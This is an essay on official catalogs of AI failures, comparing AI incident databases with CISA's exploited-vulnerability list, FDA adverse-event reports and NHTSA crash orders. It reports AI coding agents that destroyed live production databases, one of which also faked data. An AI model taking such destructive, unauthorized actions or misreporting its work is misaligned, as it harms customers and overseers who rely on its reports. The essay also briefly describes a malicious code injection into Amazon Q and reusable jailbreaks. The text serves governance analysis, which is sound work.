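# Catalogs of Real-World AI Failures as a Tool for Governing Frontier AI

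## What is a catalog of AI failures, and what could it do for governance?

In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, revealed that an AI agent had erased three months of the company's customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the AI model Claude Opus, among others, but Baba Aissa reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (2026) that online opinion went against Crane.

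A catalog of AI failures is a maintained list of cases like this one, with stated rules for what goes on it. Researchers and international bodies already keep such lists. The governance proposal is to make one official. A named body would check the evidence that a failure had happened outside the laboratory and list the confirmed failures, and the law would then require someone to fix or contain each problem. Software security has a precedent in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers have already used and sets deadlines for repairing them. In AI, the proposal mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because many products can be built on one model and share the same fault.

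### What counts as a failure

An AI incident, in the narrow sense, is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, even if no one ever does. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that tracks AI failures through the news, describes one in *Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant Vulnerability Exposes Cloud Credentials* (2026). Amazon's coding assistant ran configuration files from a code repository without asking the user, so an attacker who planted a malicious file there could run code and steal the user's cloud credentials. A failure mode is a type of failure that recurs in different systems and at different times.

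*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found that most existing collections inherit one of two definitions of an incident. The stricter is the OECD's, given in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). It requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system actually lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, and the paper explicitly classes near misses as hazards. It treats financial loss as harm to property, so Crane's lost data would count as an incident even though nobody was hurt.

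The AI Incident Database uses the wider definition. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the database as a shared record for an industry that kept repeating its mistakes. It was modeled on aviation's accident records and on CVE, the numbered public list of software vulnerabilities. Its first 1,000-plus reports drew on informal lists kept by individuals, according to *When AI Systems Fail*, by the Partnership on AI, the database's sponsor. The current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played a part. The definition therefore includes unproven harms and harms that almost happened. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage, so a robot that thrashes about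 until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on the catalog. In July 2025, in a case separate from the vulnerability above, a hacker slipped instructions to wipe users' files and cloud resources into the code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant, and Amazon shipped them in an official update. Nearly a million users were at risk, according to the OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025). Amazon told Fortune (2025) that no customer resources were affected, so the event is a hazard under the OECD's definition, not an incident. The AI Incident Database counts it as an incident, listed as *Incident 1158*.

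Even the wider definition doesn't settle the case, because someone must first establish what stopped the damage, and accounts differ. The OECD's summary attributes this to safeguards. Amazon said in a security update, quoted by PC Gamer, that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning. Under the 2026 guide, a working safeguard would normally rule out a near harm, but an attacker's syntax error probably would not. If the wiper was defective by design, it is hard to say that harm was ever close.

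The OECD's own monitor does not consistently separate incidents from hazards either. Language models sort its news stories, and the machine-written explanation for *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) justifies the label "incident" by the danger to technicians whom the robot nearly injured, which fits the OECD's own description of a hazard. The damaged equipment in the headline would have justified the label under the ordinary rule. Other writers choose their own definitions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. European and Californian law each define a narrower class of events that companies must report. Differences between the totals of two collections therefore reflect their entry rules as well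 as the failures themselves.

### Events, failure modes and legal reports

The PocketOS deletion is one of several similar incidents. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) records that a Replit coding assistant wiped a live database in July 2025. The AI Incident Database lists a case in which another agent reportedly destroyed DataTalks.Club's production database and its snapshots. In July 2026 Antipov reported, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, that Claude Opus 5 had treated a working database as a test one and destroyed it, and that backups had saved only part of the data.

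An event catalog would list these cases as four entries, while a failure-mode catalog would have a single entry, such as "coding agent with write access to live data destroys it", with the four events as evidence. Sidhu and colleagues treat counting repeats as an unsolved problem. The AI Incident Database partly addresses it by classing a new event as a "variant" if it involves the same system as a known event and has similar causes and harm.

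A law that requires repairs is easier to apply to faults than to incidents. A developer can investigate a past incident or pay compensation for it, but can repair only the underlying fault.

To support a duty to mitigate, a catalog therefore needs entries for failure modes, with events to prove that each failure mode occurs in practice and not only in a laboratory.

A public database also differs from a legal reporting regime. Anyone may submit a published account to the AI Incident Database, but nobody is required to submit one or to act on it once it appears. Its editors record allegations without ruling on them. The OECD likewise states in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that it does not independently verify the third-party information it carries. A legal regime requires named companies to notify an authority, often by a deadline, and the authority may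 keep what it learns confidential. A catalog of confirmed failures would need both mandatory company reports and a public list.

### Why testing before release is not enough

Frontier developers test their models before release, with standard evaluations and with red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model. These tests look for failures that someone has already thought of, in conditions the tester controls. Sidhu and colleagues write that they can miss behavior that emerges only in use, attacks by outsiders, and uses that nobody anticipated. The database deletions suggest another limit of testing. The damage depended on the access a customer had given the agent and on what the agent could reach with it, and a laboratory that tests the model alone sees neither. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell their editors to look beyond the model to the tools, permissions, people and workflows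 around it.

A record of failures has the opposite weakness, since it can include only events that have already harmed someone or come close to it. That is a terrible way to learn about failures that could kill thousands of people at once, though it is tolerable for failures like lost databases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends basing policy on prediction, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harm.

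### The California Report's case for reporting

The California Report, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024 and published in June 2025, starts from the premise that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. It proposes adverse-event reporting, the systematic collection of reports of harm that may be connected with a product, before anyone has established the cause. US agencies already run such systems for vaccines, aircraft and cars.

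Bommasani and colleagues expect four benefits:

- Regulators would learn of harms that nobody had predicted, because a reporting rule can describe bad outcomes without listing every possible cause.
- Companies that saw a problem spreading would have reason to fix it before it grew into a disaster or a lawsuit.
- Government and industry would share information faster, and in a common format.
- The cost would stay modest, since a company pays for a report only when something has gone wrong.

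The paper qualifies the last of these, because somebody has to read the reports. It cites an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though it says the benefits likely far exceed that. It also notes that an agency must define what is reportable and deal with incidents that go unreported. In vaccine safety, some evidence points to low compliance even where reporting is mandatory.

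They advise starting with a narrow set of harms and widening it later, requiring reports from developers while inviting them from users, passing reports to agencies that already have authority over the field in question, and using existing legal powers where those suffice. Starting narrow makes sense for an office that would otherwise receive more trivial reports than it could handle, but it gives up part of the first benefit, because an unforeseen kind of harm may fall outside a tight definition. Bommasani and colleagues also raise the idea of excusing developers from mandatory reporting if they test sufficiently before release and publish a summary of the results, which is harder to defend. If testing misses the failures that appear only in use, the exemption would free companies from reporting the failures for which their reports would add something.

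The paper also presents reporting as a starting point that need not place further requirements on anyone, whereas a catalog that triggers a duty would be considerably more demanding.

### From failure to checked repair

For a failure to lead to a lasting repair, someone must detect it, report it, confirm it, list it in a catalog, act on it and check that the repair works.

Detecting AI failures often depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Harm that is spread thinly over many people may never appear in a developer's logs. And when a company notices a failure but tells no one, the cloud providers, customers and rival developers who have other relevant information cannot combine it with what the company knows.

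The PocketOS and Amazon Q cases lack confirmation. The founder, toolmaker, hacker and commentators can each give their own version, and a public database can publish them all as allegations. But a government cannot fairly require a company to make a repair on the basis of an accusation that no one has tested.

If a regulator confirms a failure but doesn't publish it, the developer may fix its own product, but everyone else stays exposed. This matters more for AI than for most products because different models can share the same fault. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can reuse a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around one language model's restrictions, against many others. A public entry with a stable number, like those CVE gives to software flaws, lets a hospital or a software firm check whether a known failure affects the system it runs.

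A catalog of failures does not reduce risk by itself, a point Sidhu and colleagues make about incident data in general. Someone needs the authority to require action, and someone else needs to be in a position to take it. In the case of a deleted database, the party able to act might be the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool or the customer who granted the permissions.

The check at the end is the easiest step to leave out, because a company's announcement of a fix is easily mistaken for the fix itself. Reporting forms can add to the confusion. The European Commission's template has a field for an incident's "end date" but doesn't define the term, and Sidhu and colleagues observe that a company could enter the day it repaired the system or the day the harm stopped.

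A failure has to pass through all six steps, so modest losses at each add up quickly. If each step independently succeeded 80% of the time, only about a quarter of failures would end in a verified repair.

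## How does the list of exploited software flaws turn evidence into a duty?

CISA started the KEV catalog in November 2021, when federal agencies had far more software flaws than they could fix. The catalog's deadlines for fixing flaws bind civilian executive-branch agencies that run the affected software.

### What gets a flaw onto the list

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* explains the three conditions a flaw must meet to be listed. It must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and the people running the software must have a clear action to take.

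CVE numbers come from a program that CISA sponsors and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs. Organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, each within an agreed scope. An authority can be a software vendor, an open-source project or a research group, so a vendor can number the flaws in its own products. A published record needs only the number, a description and one public reference. A flaw can get a number whether or not anyone has attacked it.

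Most flaws left off the list lack evidence of exploitation. CISA looks for reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. The attack need not succeed or cause harm, so near misses count. An attack qualifies even if the code fails because the target turns out not to be vulnerable, or if it runs only on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines doesn't count, and neither does a proof of concept, the code researchers write to demonstrate that an attack would work.

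The FAQ for CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog, explains how staff check the evidence. When a security firm, a researcher or another government reports an attack, CISA meets with them to review the evidence. It accepts a vendor's own security advisory as accurate, which is reasonable because a vendor seldom gains by announcing that its product has been attacked. For news stories, academic papers and other companies' press releases, analysts check the wording and the original sources. If they don't consider the information "100% accurate", they make an internal note and leave the flaw off the list until better evidence turns up. Once the evidence is good enough, CISA aims to list the flaw within 24 hours.

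CISA has also had a public nomination form since May 21, 2026, which CIO Dive reported is open to vendors, independent researchers and anyone else. Each nomination must include the CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation (CISA, 2026). The agency expects as many as 2,725 submissions a year, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Announces KEV Nominations* (2026). People could already write in by email, but Mayuresh Dani of the security firm Qualys complained in The Record's *CISA to allow researchers to report vulnerabilities to exploited bugs catalog* that CISA never published how many of those emails led to a listing. Dani also said it remained to be seen how CISA would verify nominations and keep false reports out.

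The remedy is usually an update from the vendor. If the vendor no longer supports the product, or nobody can update it, the required action is to disconnect the product from the network. CISA removes an entry from the list only when the vendor's update causes more trouble than the flaw, and restores the entry once the vendor has fixed the update.

Under these conditions, a flaw that attackers are using but that nobody yet knows how to fix may stay off the list. Ben Edwards of the security-ratings firm Bitsight suspects that CISA also leaves out flaws unlikely to affect federal agencies, such as those in the video game Minecraft. His *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) is the most detailed study of how quickly organizations repair listed flaws.

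### Who has to act

The catalog gets its legal force from a binding operational directive, an order that the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue under title 44 of the US Code and that civilian agencies must follow. The current directive, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), exempts national security systems and certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies.

The duty falls on the agency that runs the software. The directive does not bind the vendor that wrote the flawed code or private companies that run the same product. By the time CISA lists a flaw, the vendor has normally released a fix, and the remaining work is installing it on every affected machine.

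Private firms that work for the government can still be bound through contracts or certification. The directive applies to contractors only if their contract requires it, but it requires agencies to review their contracts, as Covington's lawyers explain on Inside Privacy. Cloud providers face a stricter requirement because FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for government use, will make matching rules mandatory on December 7, 2026. A provider that hasn't adopted them by March 7, 2027 will lose its certification, which is a condition of selling to agencies. The FedRAMP rules allow a provider to miss the deadline for fixing a listed flaw if it has valid technical reasons.

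### Deadlines under the 2021 directive

By default, BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten either deadline when it saw a grave risk, and it granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't apply the fix in time had to take the affected machine off the network.

CISA soon departed from its default deadlines. Edwards found that by the spring of 2022 it was giving most new entries a three-week deadline, without explaining why. By 2026, deadlines of three days or even 24 hours had become more common. The Record reported that officials had floated a three-day limit for every new entry because they feared that attackers with powerful AI systems could write working exploits much faster.

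The directive also set no penalty for agencies that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Any pressure to comply came from reporting requirements. Agencies had to report the status of listed flaws through a federal dashboard, and each year CISA reported their progress to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director.

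### Deadlines under the 2026 directive

On June 10, 2026 CISA replaced that scheme with BOD 26-04, which ExecutiveGov reported also revokes an older directive on internet-accessible systems. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS, the standard severity score, Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, explained. Four questions now set the deadline:

- Is the machine publicly exposed, meaning that untrusted people can reach it over a public network?
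- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Would a successful attack give them total control of the software (or all the information on the system), or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every CVE number. Each agency must answer the first itself, because exposure depends on where a machine sits on the network. The same flaw can therefore have different deadlines on two machines in the same building.

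The answers combine into sixteen cases, which the software-security center CERT/CC sets out in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. Arranged in pairs, they give the difference that a listing makes:

| Machine and flaw | Deadline if not listed | Deadline if listed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, automatable, total control | 3 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Exposed, automatable, partial control | 14 days | 3 days |
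| Exposed, not automatable, total control | 14 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Exposed, not automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, automatable, total control | 60 days | 3 days, plus forensic check |
| Not exposed, automatable, partial control | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable, total control | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| Not exposed, not automatable, partial control | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

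Listing a flaw shortens the deadline in seven of the eight pairs, and every listed flaw must be fixed within two weeks. In the top row the deadline is three days whether or not the flaw is listed, so the directive requires urgent repair even without evidence of an attack. This is a significant change from the 2021 approach. Even in that row, listing adds a forensic check, in which the agency looks for signs that someone has already broken in, because a patch rarely removes an intruder who got in before it was applied.

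Compliance Hub (2026) works through two entries whose deadlines run from August 26, 2026. The first, CVE-2026-8452, is in NetScaler, a Citrix product that manages traffic and remote access to an organization's applications. These devices typically face the internet, attackers can automate the attack, and success gives total control. Those facts, together with the listing, put the flaw in the top row of the table, so agencies had until August 29. The second, CVE-2015-3246, is an eleven-year-old flaw in libuser, a Linux library that manages user accounts. Only an attacker who is already on the machine can use it, so agencies had until September 9. Under the old defaults, they would have had two weeks for NetScaler and six months for libuser.

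The deadline can change with the circumstances. If a listed flaw gives attackers total control but they can't automate the attack, an agency that takes the affected machine off the public internet has 14 days instead of three. Doing this wouldn't extend the deadline for the NetScaler flaw, because attackers can automate that attack.

Under CISA's guidance for the three-day cases, an agency should determine within two hours of a listing whether it has an emergency. Within a day, it should save the contents of the machine's memory and then patch the machine. A report on any intrusion is due by the end of the third day.

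The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also pointed out that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no patch. Agencies don't have to meet the new timelines in every case until December 7, 2026, so there is no record yet of how well they cope. One executive whom Mascellino interviewed doubted that anyone would check whether agencies were really assessing risk, given the deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. Meanwhile, CISA has kept setting short deadlines. On Tuesday, October 27, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline that left agencies two days.

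### Does listing speed up repair?

Organizations fix listed flaws faster than unlisted ones. Edwards used Bitsight's internet scans, which covered more than a million organizations in 2023, to record when each flaw was first and last seen on an organization's machines. The scans could detect about a fifth of the flaws in the catalog. Half of the listed flaws were gone after about 175 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones.

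That makes listed flaws about 3.5 times faster to fix, but this figure, which The Record repeats without qualification, overstates the catalog's effect. Nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in the sample had the top severity rating, compared with 30 percent of the others, and organizations hurry to fix severe flaws whether or not CISA lists them. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, listed flaws were fixed 2.6 times faster if they were critical, 1.8 times faster if they were high-severity, and barely faster if they were medium-severity.

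Even those smaller ratios can't be attributed to listing alone. A flaw that attackers are using also attracts news coverage, vendor warnings and worried questions from management, all of which would happen without a catalog. The entry rules also skew the comparison, since every listed flaw has a known remedy and some unlisted ones may not. In Edwards's data, organizations fixed listed flaws known to be used in ransomware attacks about 2.5 times faster than other listed flaws, a gap that listing can't explain because both groups were on the list.

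Comparing federal agencies with other organizations is more useful because everyone can read the catalog, but only the agencies have to follow it. The gap between them therefore gives some indication of the duty's effect, separate from that of the information. Agencies were 63 percent more likely to fix a listed flaw by its deadline, and the absolute difference averaged about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, for example, agencies fixed 53.6 percent on time and other organizations fixed 34.2 percent.

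Agencies might have fixed listed flaws faster than other organizations even without the directive. Many are large, and Edwards found that large organizations generally fix these flaws faster. But the wider government sector, which includes state and local bodies that the directive doesn't bind, was among the slower sectors, so it is less likely that agencies are quick simply because they are governmental. A firmer answer would need the same comparison for the years before November 2021, to see whether the gap opened when the duty began, and Edwards doesn't provide one. It is still reasonable to think that the duty helped by roughly those 15 points, even though no agency faced a penalty for being late.

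Across all organizations, only 40 percent of detected cases were fixed by CISA's deadline. Sixteen flaws in the sample were never fixed on time by anyone, though some were old flaws on machines their owners had probably forgotten.

More recent figures, from Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, are worse. The annual report covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). In findings quoted by CyberScoop, more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the KEV catalog, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

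Qualys supplied Verizon with over a billion repair records, and its own account, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), helps to explain the slowdown. The median time to close an instance, meaning one flaw on one machine, held steady at nine days. That is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, since a flaw is fully patched only when an organization has dealt with the last affected machine. But the number of instances grew by 78 percent in a year, to 527 million, and 35 percent were still open four weeks after listing, compared with 27 percent the year before. Qualys sells automated repair tools, so it has an interest in concluding that human teams have reached their limit, but the growth in workload is still a plausible cause of the slowdown.

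None of these newer figures compares listed flaws with unlisted ones, so they can't show whether the catalog has stopped working. They do show that setting a deadline doesn't give organizations more staff to meet it. Abbasi also found that organizations had fixed 12.1 percent of instances before CISA listed the flaw, so the catalog didn't cause those fixes.

Many private companies use the catalog even though it doesn't bind them. CISA recommends it to everyone, and security vendors have built it into their scanning products. AFCEA reported that when the agency launched the 2026 directive, it "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators to follow it too. Wiley Rein's lawyers worry that people will treat deadlines written for federal agencies as a general standard of good conduct.

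### Why a short list helps

Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

No agency can repair 100,000 flaws in a year, and severity scores don't narrow them down enough. CISA explains in its answers on BOD 22-01 that many flaws with a critical score are so complex that nobody has ever used them outside a laboratory, while some of the worst attacks have chained together several flaws with modest scores. Evidence of exploitation is a better filter because it reflects what attackers do. If 1.4 percent of this year's flaws show such evidence, about 1,400 would qualify. The KEV catalog is even more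 selective, with only about 1,500 entries in total at the end of 2025. An agency can check a list of that length against its software inventory every day.

Like any record of past failures, the catalog comes too late for the first victims. CISA estimated in 2021 that 42 percent of exploited flaws are used on the day they become public and 75 percent within 28 days. A listing helps the organizations that attackers haven't reached yet, and there are more of these when the evidence gets to CISA quickly. Dani told The Record that some practitioners now regard the catalog as a trailing indicator, and commercial alternatives compete with it. The 2026 directive partly addresses the delay by also requiring fast repair of the most dangerous unlisted flaws.

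### AI software on the list

CISA's catalog already includes flaws in software built around AI models, such as Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, and LiteLLM, a gateway that passes an application's requests to models from many companies. One of the Langflow flaws, CVE-2025-3248, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run their own code on it without logging in. Its CVE record lists the affected versions, all those before 1.3.0, and the remedy was to upgrade. This was an ordinary web-server flaw that didn't depend on how a language model behaves, and the KEV process handled it like any other.

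The PocketOS deletion would not get through that process. When a coding agent erases a customer's database, the behavior usually has no CVE number. It has no range of affected versions either, because whether the agent does it can depend on the instructions, the permissions and chance events in a single session as much as on the model. There is seldom a patch that a customer could install by a given date. Because the agent was PocketOS's own tool and nobody was attacking, the deletion would not even meet CISA's definition of exploitation, which requires someone to have run malicious code without the owner's permission.

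## How do reports of harm from medicines and vehicles lead to binding action?

Regulators of medicines and cars often start with much less than CISA requires for a listing. They collect reports of harm, such as a patient's liver failing or a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, even though nobody may yet know whether the product was at fault or how to fix it. A report alone proves nothing and doesn't oblige anyone to change the product, but it can start an inquiry, which can lead to a separate legal act such as a label change or a recall. The PocketOS deletion, which had no CVE number or patch, could have entered a system like this within days.

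### Who has to report to the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports on medicines and medical devices. Its rules put most of the work on manufacturers.

| Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug manufacturer | Reactions that are both serious and missing from the drug's label | 15 calendar days |
| Drug manufacturer | Other reactions | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly |
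| Device manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | 30 calendar days |
| Device manufacturer | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | 5 working days |
| Hospitals and nursing homes | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | 10 working days |

The malfunction rule covers near misses, since a device failure can be reportable even if it hurt no one. Doctors and patients can report a drug reaction or a device problem to the FDA, but they generally don't have to. About 90 percent of device reports come from manufacturers under the mandatory rules, according to an estimate cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim.

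Reporting deadlines start the day a company learns of an event, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Under FDA rules, a report is not an admission that the product caused the harm. Without that rule, a company's lawyers would have good reason to delay each report until the investigation was over.

### How reports become a signal

The FDA receives well over a million drug reports a year, too many to investigate one at a time, so analysts screen them for drug and reaction pairs that appear more often than expected. One of the simplest screens is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis set out in *Use of Proportional Reporting Ratios (PRRs) for Signal Generation from Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reports* (2001). The ratio compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a reaction with the share among reports on all other drugs.

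Suppose that a database holds 400 reports on a new drug and 100,000 on everything else:

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | a = 20 | b = 380 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 |

The ratio is [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]. Liver injury appears in 20 of the new drug's 400 reports, or 5 percent, and in 1,000 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs, or 1 percent, so the ratio is 5. If the new drug were like the others, about four of its reports would mention liver injury instead of 20.

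Evans and colleagues treated a combination as a signal if it had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 60. The FDA's own analysts mostly use a related method that shrinks ratios based on only a few reports.

The formula uses only counts of reports, not the number of people who took the drug, so a ratio of 5 does not mean that the drug makes liver injury five times more likely. Twenty reports would mean one reported injury for every 500 patients if 10,000 people took the drug, and one for every 500,000 if ten million did, but the ratio would be 5 in both cases.

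The ratio can also change when the risk doesn't. If the drug also caused a rash, and 600 patients reported it, liver injury would fall to 20 of 1,000 reports and the ratio would drop from 5 to 2, although the risk to the liver would be the same. If news coverage instead prompted 20 more people to report liver injuries that would otherwise have gone unreported, the ratio would rise to about 9.5. A drug that doctors mainly give to heavy drinkers would show a high ratio for liver injury even if it were harmless.

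The method's main advantage is that it tolerates a lot of missing data. If doctors report only one in 20 of every kind of reaction, a and b shrink in the same proportion and the ratio stays the same. The ratio becomes misleading when people are especially likely to report one reaction to one drug, which publicity tends to cause.

### From signal to legal order

Once a combination of drug and harm stands out, reviewers read the individual reports. They check whether the harm began after the patient started the drug, whether it ended after the patient stopped taking it, and whether another illness or medicine could explain it. They may then turn to insurance claims, hospital records or clinical trials, which, unlike the reports, show how many people took the drug.

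One good report can matter more than a high ratio. In September 2024 the FDA added a warning about liver injury to the label of fezolinetant, a drug for menopausal hot flashes, and recommended more frequent liver tests. It did so after reviewing a report of a patient who had developed signs of liver injury after about 40 days of treatment. When the patient stopped taking the drug, the symptoms gradually cleared and the blood tests returned to normal. In December the FDA upgraded the warning to a boxed warning, the most prominent kind.

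A 2007 law lets the FDA force a label change. The FDA notifies the manufacturer of the new safety information, and the manufacturer has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If they can't agree, the FDA can order the change. A warning requires only reasonable evidence of a causal association, and FDA rules explicitly don't require definite proof of causation. This is a lower standard of proof than CISA's, and it is easier to justify because adding a warning is less drastic than removing a product.

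For more dangerous drugs, the FDA can restrict who may prescribe or dispense them, and it can withdraw a drug's approval after offering the company a hearing. It has no general power to order prescription drug recalls, so companies carry out most of them themselves, sometimes at the agency's request. It can order a recall of a medical device if it finds a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, but manufacturers nearly always act first. Each power has its own legal test, and reaching a certain number of reports does not automatically meet it.

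### How much goes unreported

Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated the share of known reactions that went unreported. The median estimate was 94 percent, and the middle half ranged from 82 to 98 percent. In some studies of general practice, the median was 95 percent for all reactions and 80 percent for serious ones, but in hospital studies it was about 95 percent even for serious reactions.

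A regulator can't correct for underreporting by multiplying its counts by 17, because the unreported share varies so much between drugs, reactions and places. It also can't treat a lack of reports as a sign that a drug is safe.

Later reviews examined why health professionals don't report adverse reactions. In *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) found that the most common reason was a belief that only severe reactions need reporting, which appeared in 95 percent of the studies they reviewed. In 72 percent of the studies, professionals feared looking foolish for reporting only a suspicion. An update by García-Abeijon and colleagues (2023) again found ignorance of the rules and lack of time or interest among the most common reasons. Ordinary chatbot users don't have these professionals' training, official reporting form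 or duty to patients, so voluntary reports of AI failures could easily be even scarcer.

### Reports on medical devices that use AI

The FDA's device reports already cover some AI products, such as software that reads scans. In *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated with FDA Medical Device Reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports on AI-enabled devices to see whether the AI had contributed to the reported problem. It may have contributed in 108 of them, about a quarter. Another 148, over a third, contained too little information to tell.

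*More than Algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined 266 such reports from 2015 to 2021. Sixteen percent described actual harm, and most of the rest described hazards. The largest contributor, in 82 percent of cases, was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, rather than with how the algorithm processed it. User errors made up only 7 percent of the events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as device faults. A report that recorded only the model's output would leave out most of this information.

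*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined reports on about 950 devices and concluded that the existing system can't properly assess their safety. The reporting forms suit devices that visibly break, but an AI model can gradually become less accurate as its patients come to differ from those in its training data. When such a model misses a tumor, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and the doctor may have no reason to suspect the software or file a report. Statistical screening can't detect these unreported failures because it only finds patterns among submitted reports.

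### The standing order on automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, avoids some of these problems by requiring reports of crashes whether or not anyone suspects a defect. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that reports under its older early-warning system arrive quarterly, depend on someone having alleged a defect, and don't identify cars with automated systems. In June 2021 the agency therefore issued a standing order requiring crash reports from named manufacturers and operators.

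The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A company must report a crash on a public road within five days if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

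- Someone died or went to hospital for treatment.
- A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.
- An airbag deployed.
- A vehicle needed towing, if the crash involved an automated driving system.

Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems go into monthly reports if, for example, the company expects the property damage to exceed $1,000.

The five days start when the company has "notice", which can come from a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". CISA's analysts leave a flaw off their list until they are sure of the evidence. Their stricter standard makes sense because a KEV listing triggers a repair deadline, while a crash report leads at most to some questions. A company that reports late or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped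 at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA publishes most of what it receives. Companies may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written narrative of the crash. Outsiders would most need these items to tell whether several crashes share a failure mode.

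Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to file an update on the tenth day. NHTSA dropped the one-day rule because it forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency itself often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also called the agency directly after a notable crash. Dropping the rule seems sensible, since a regulator gains little from a deadline shorter than its own response time. The amendment also ended duplicate reports from different companies on the same crash, and the estimated annual paperwork fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

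The order was issued in April 2025 and expires after three years. The paperwork rules also require approval from the White House budget office, and in 2026 NHTSA asked the office to extend that approval for three more years.

### The Cruise case

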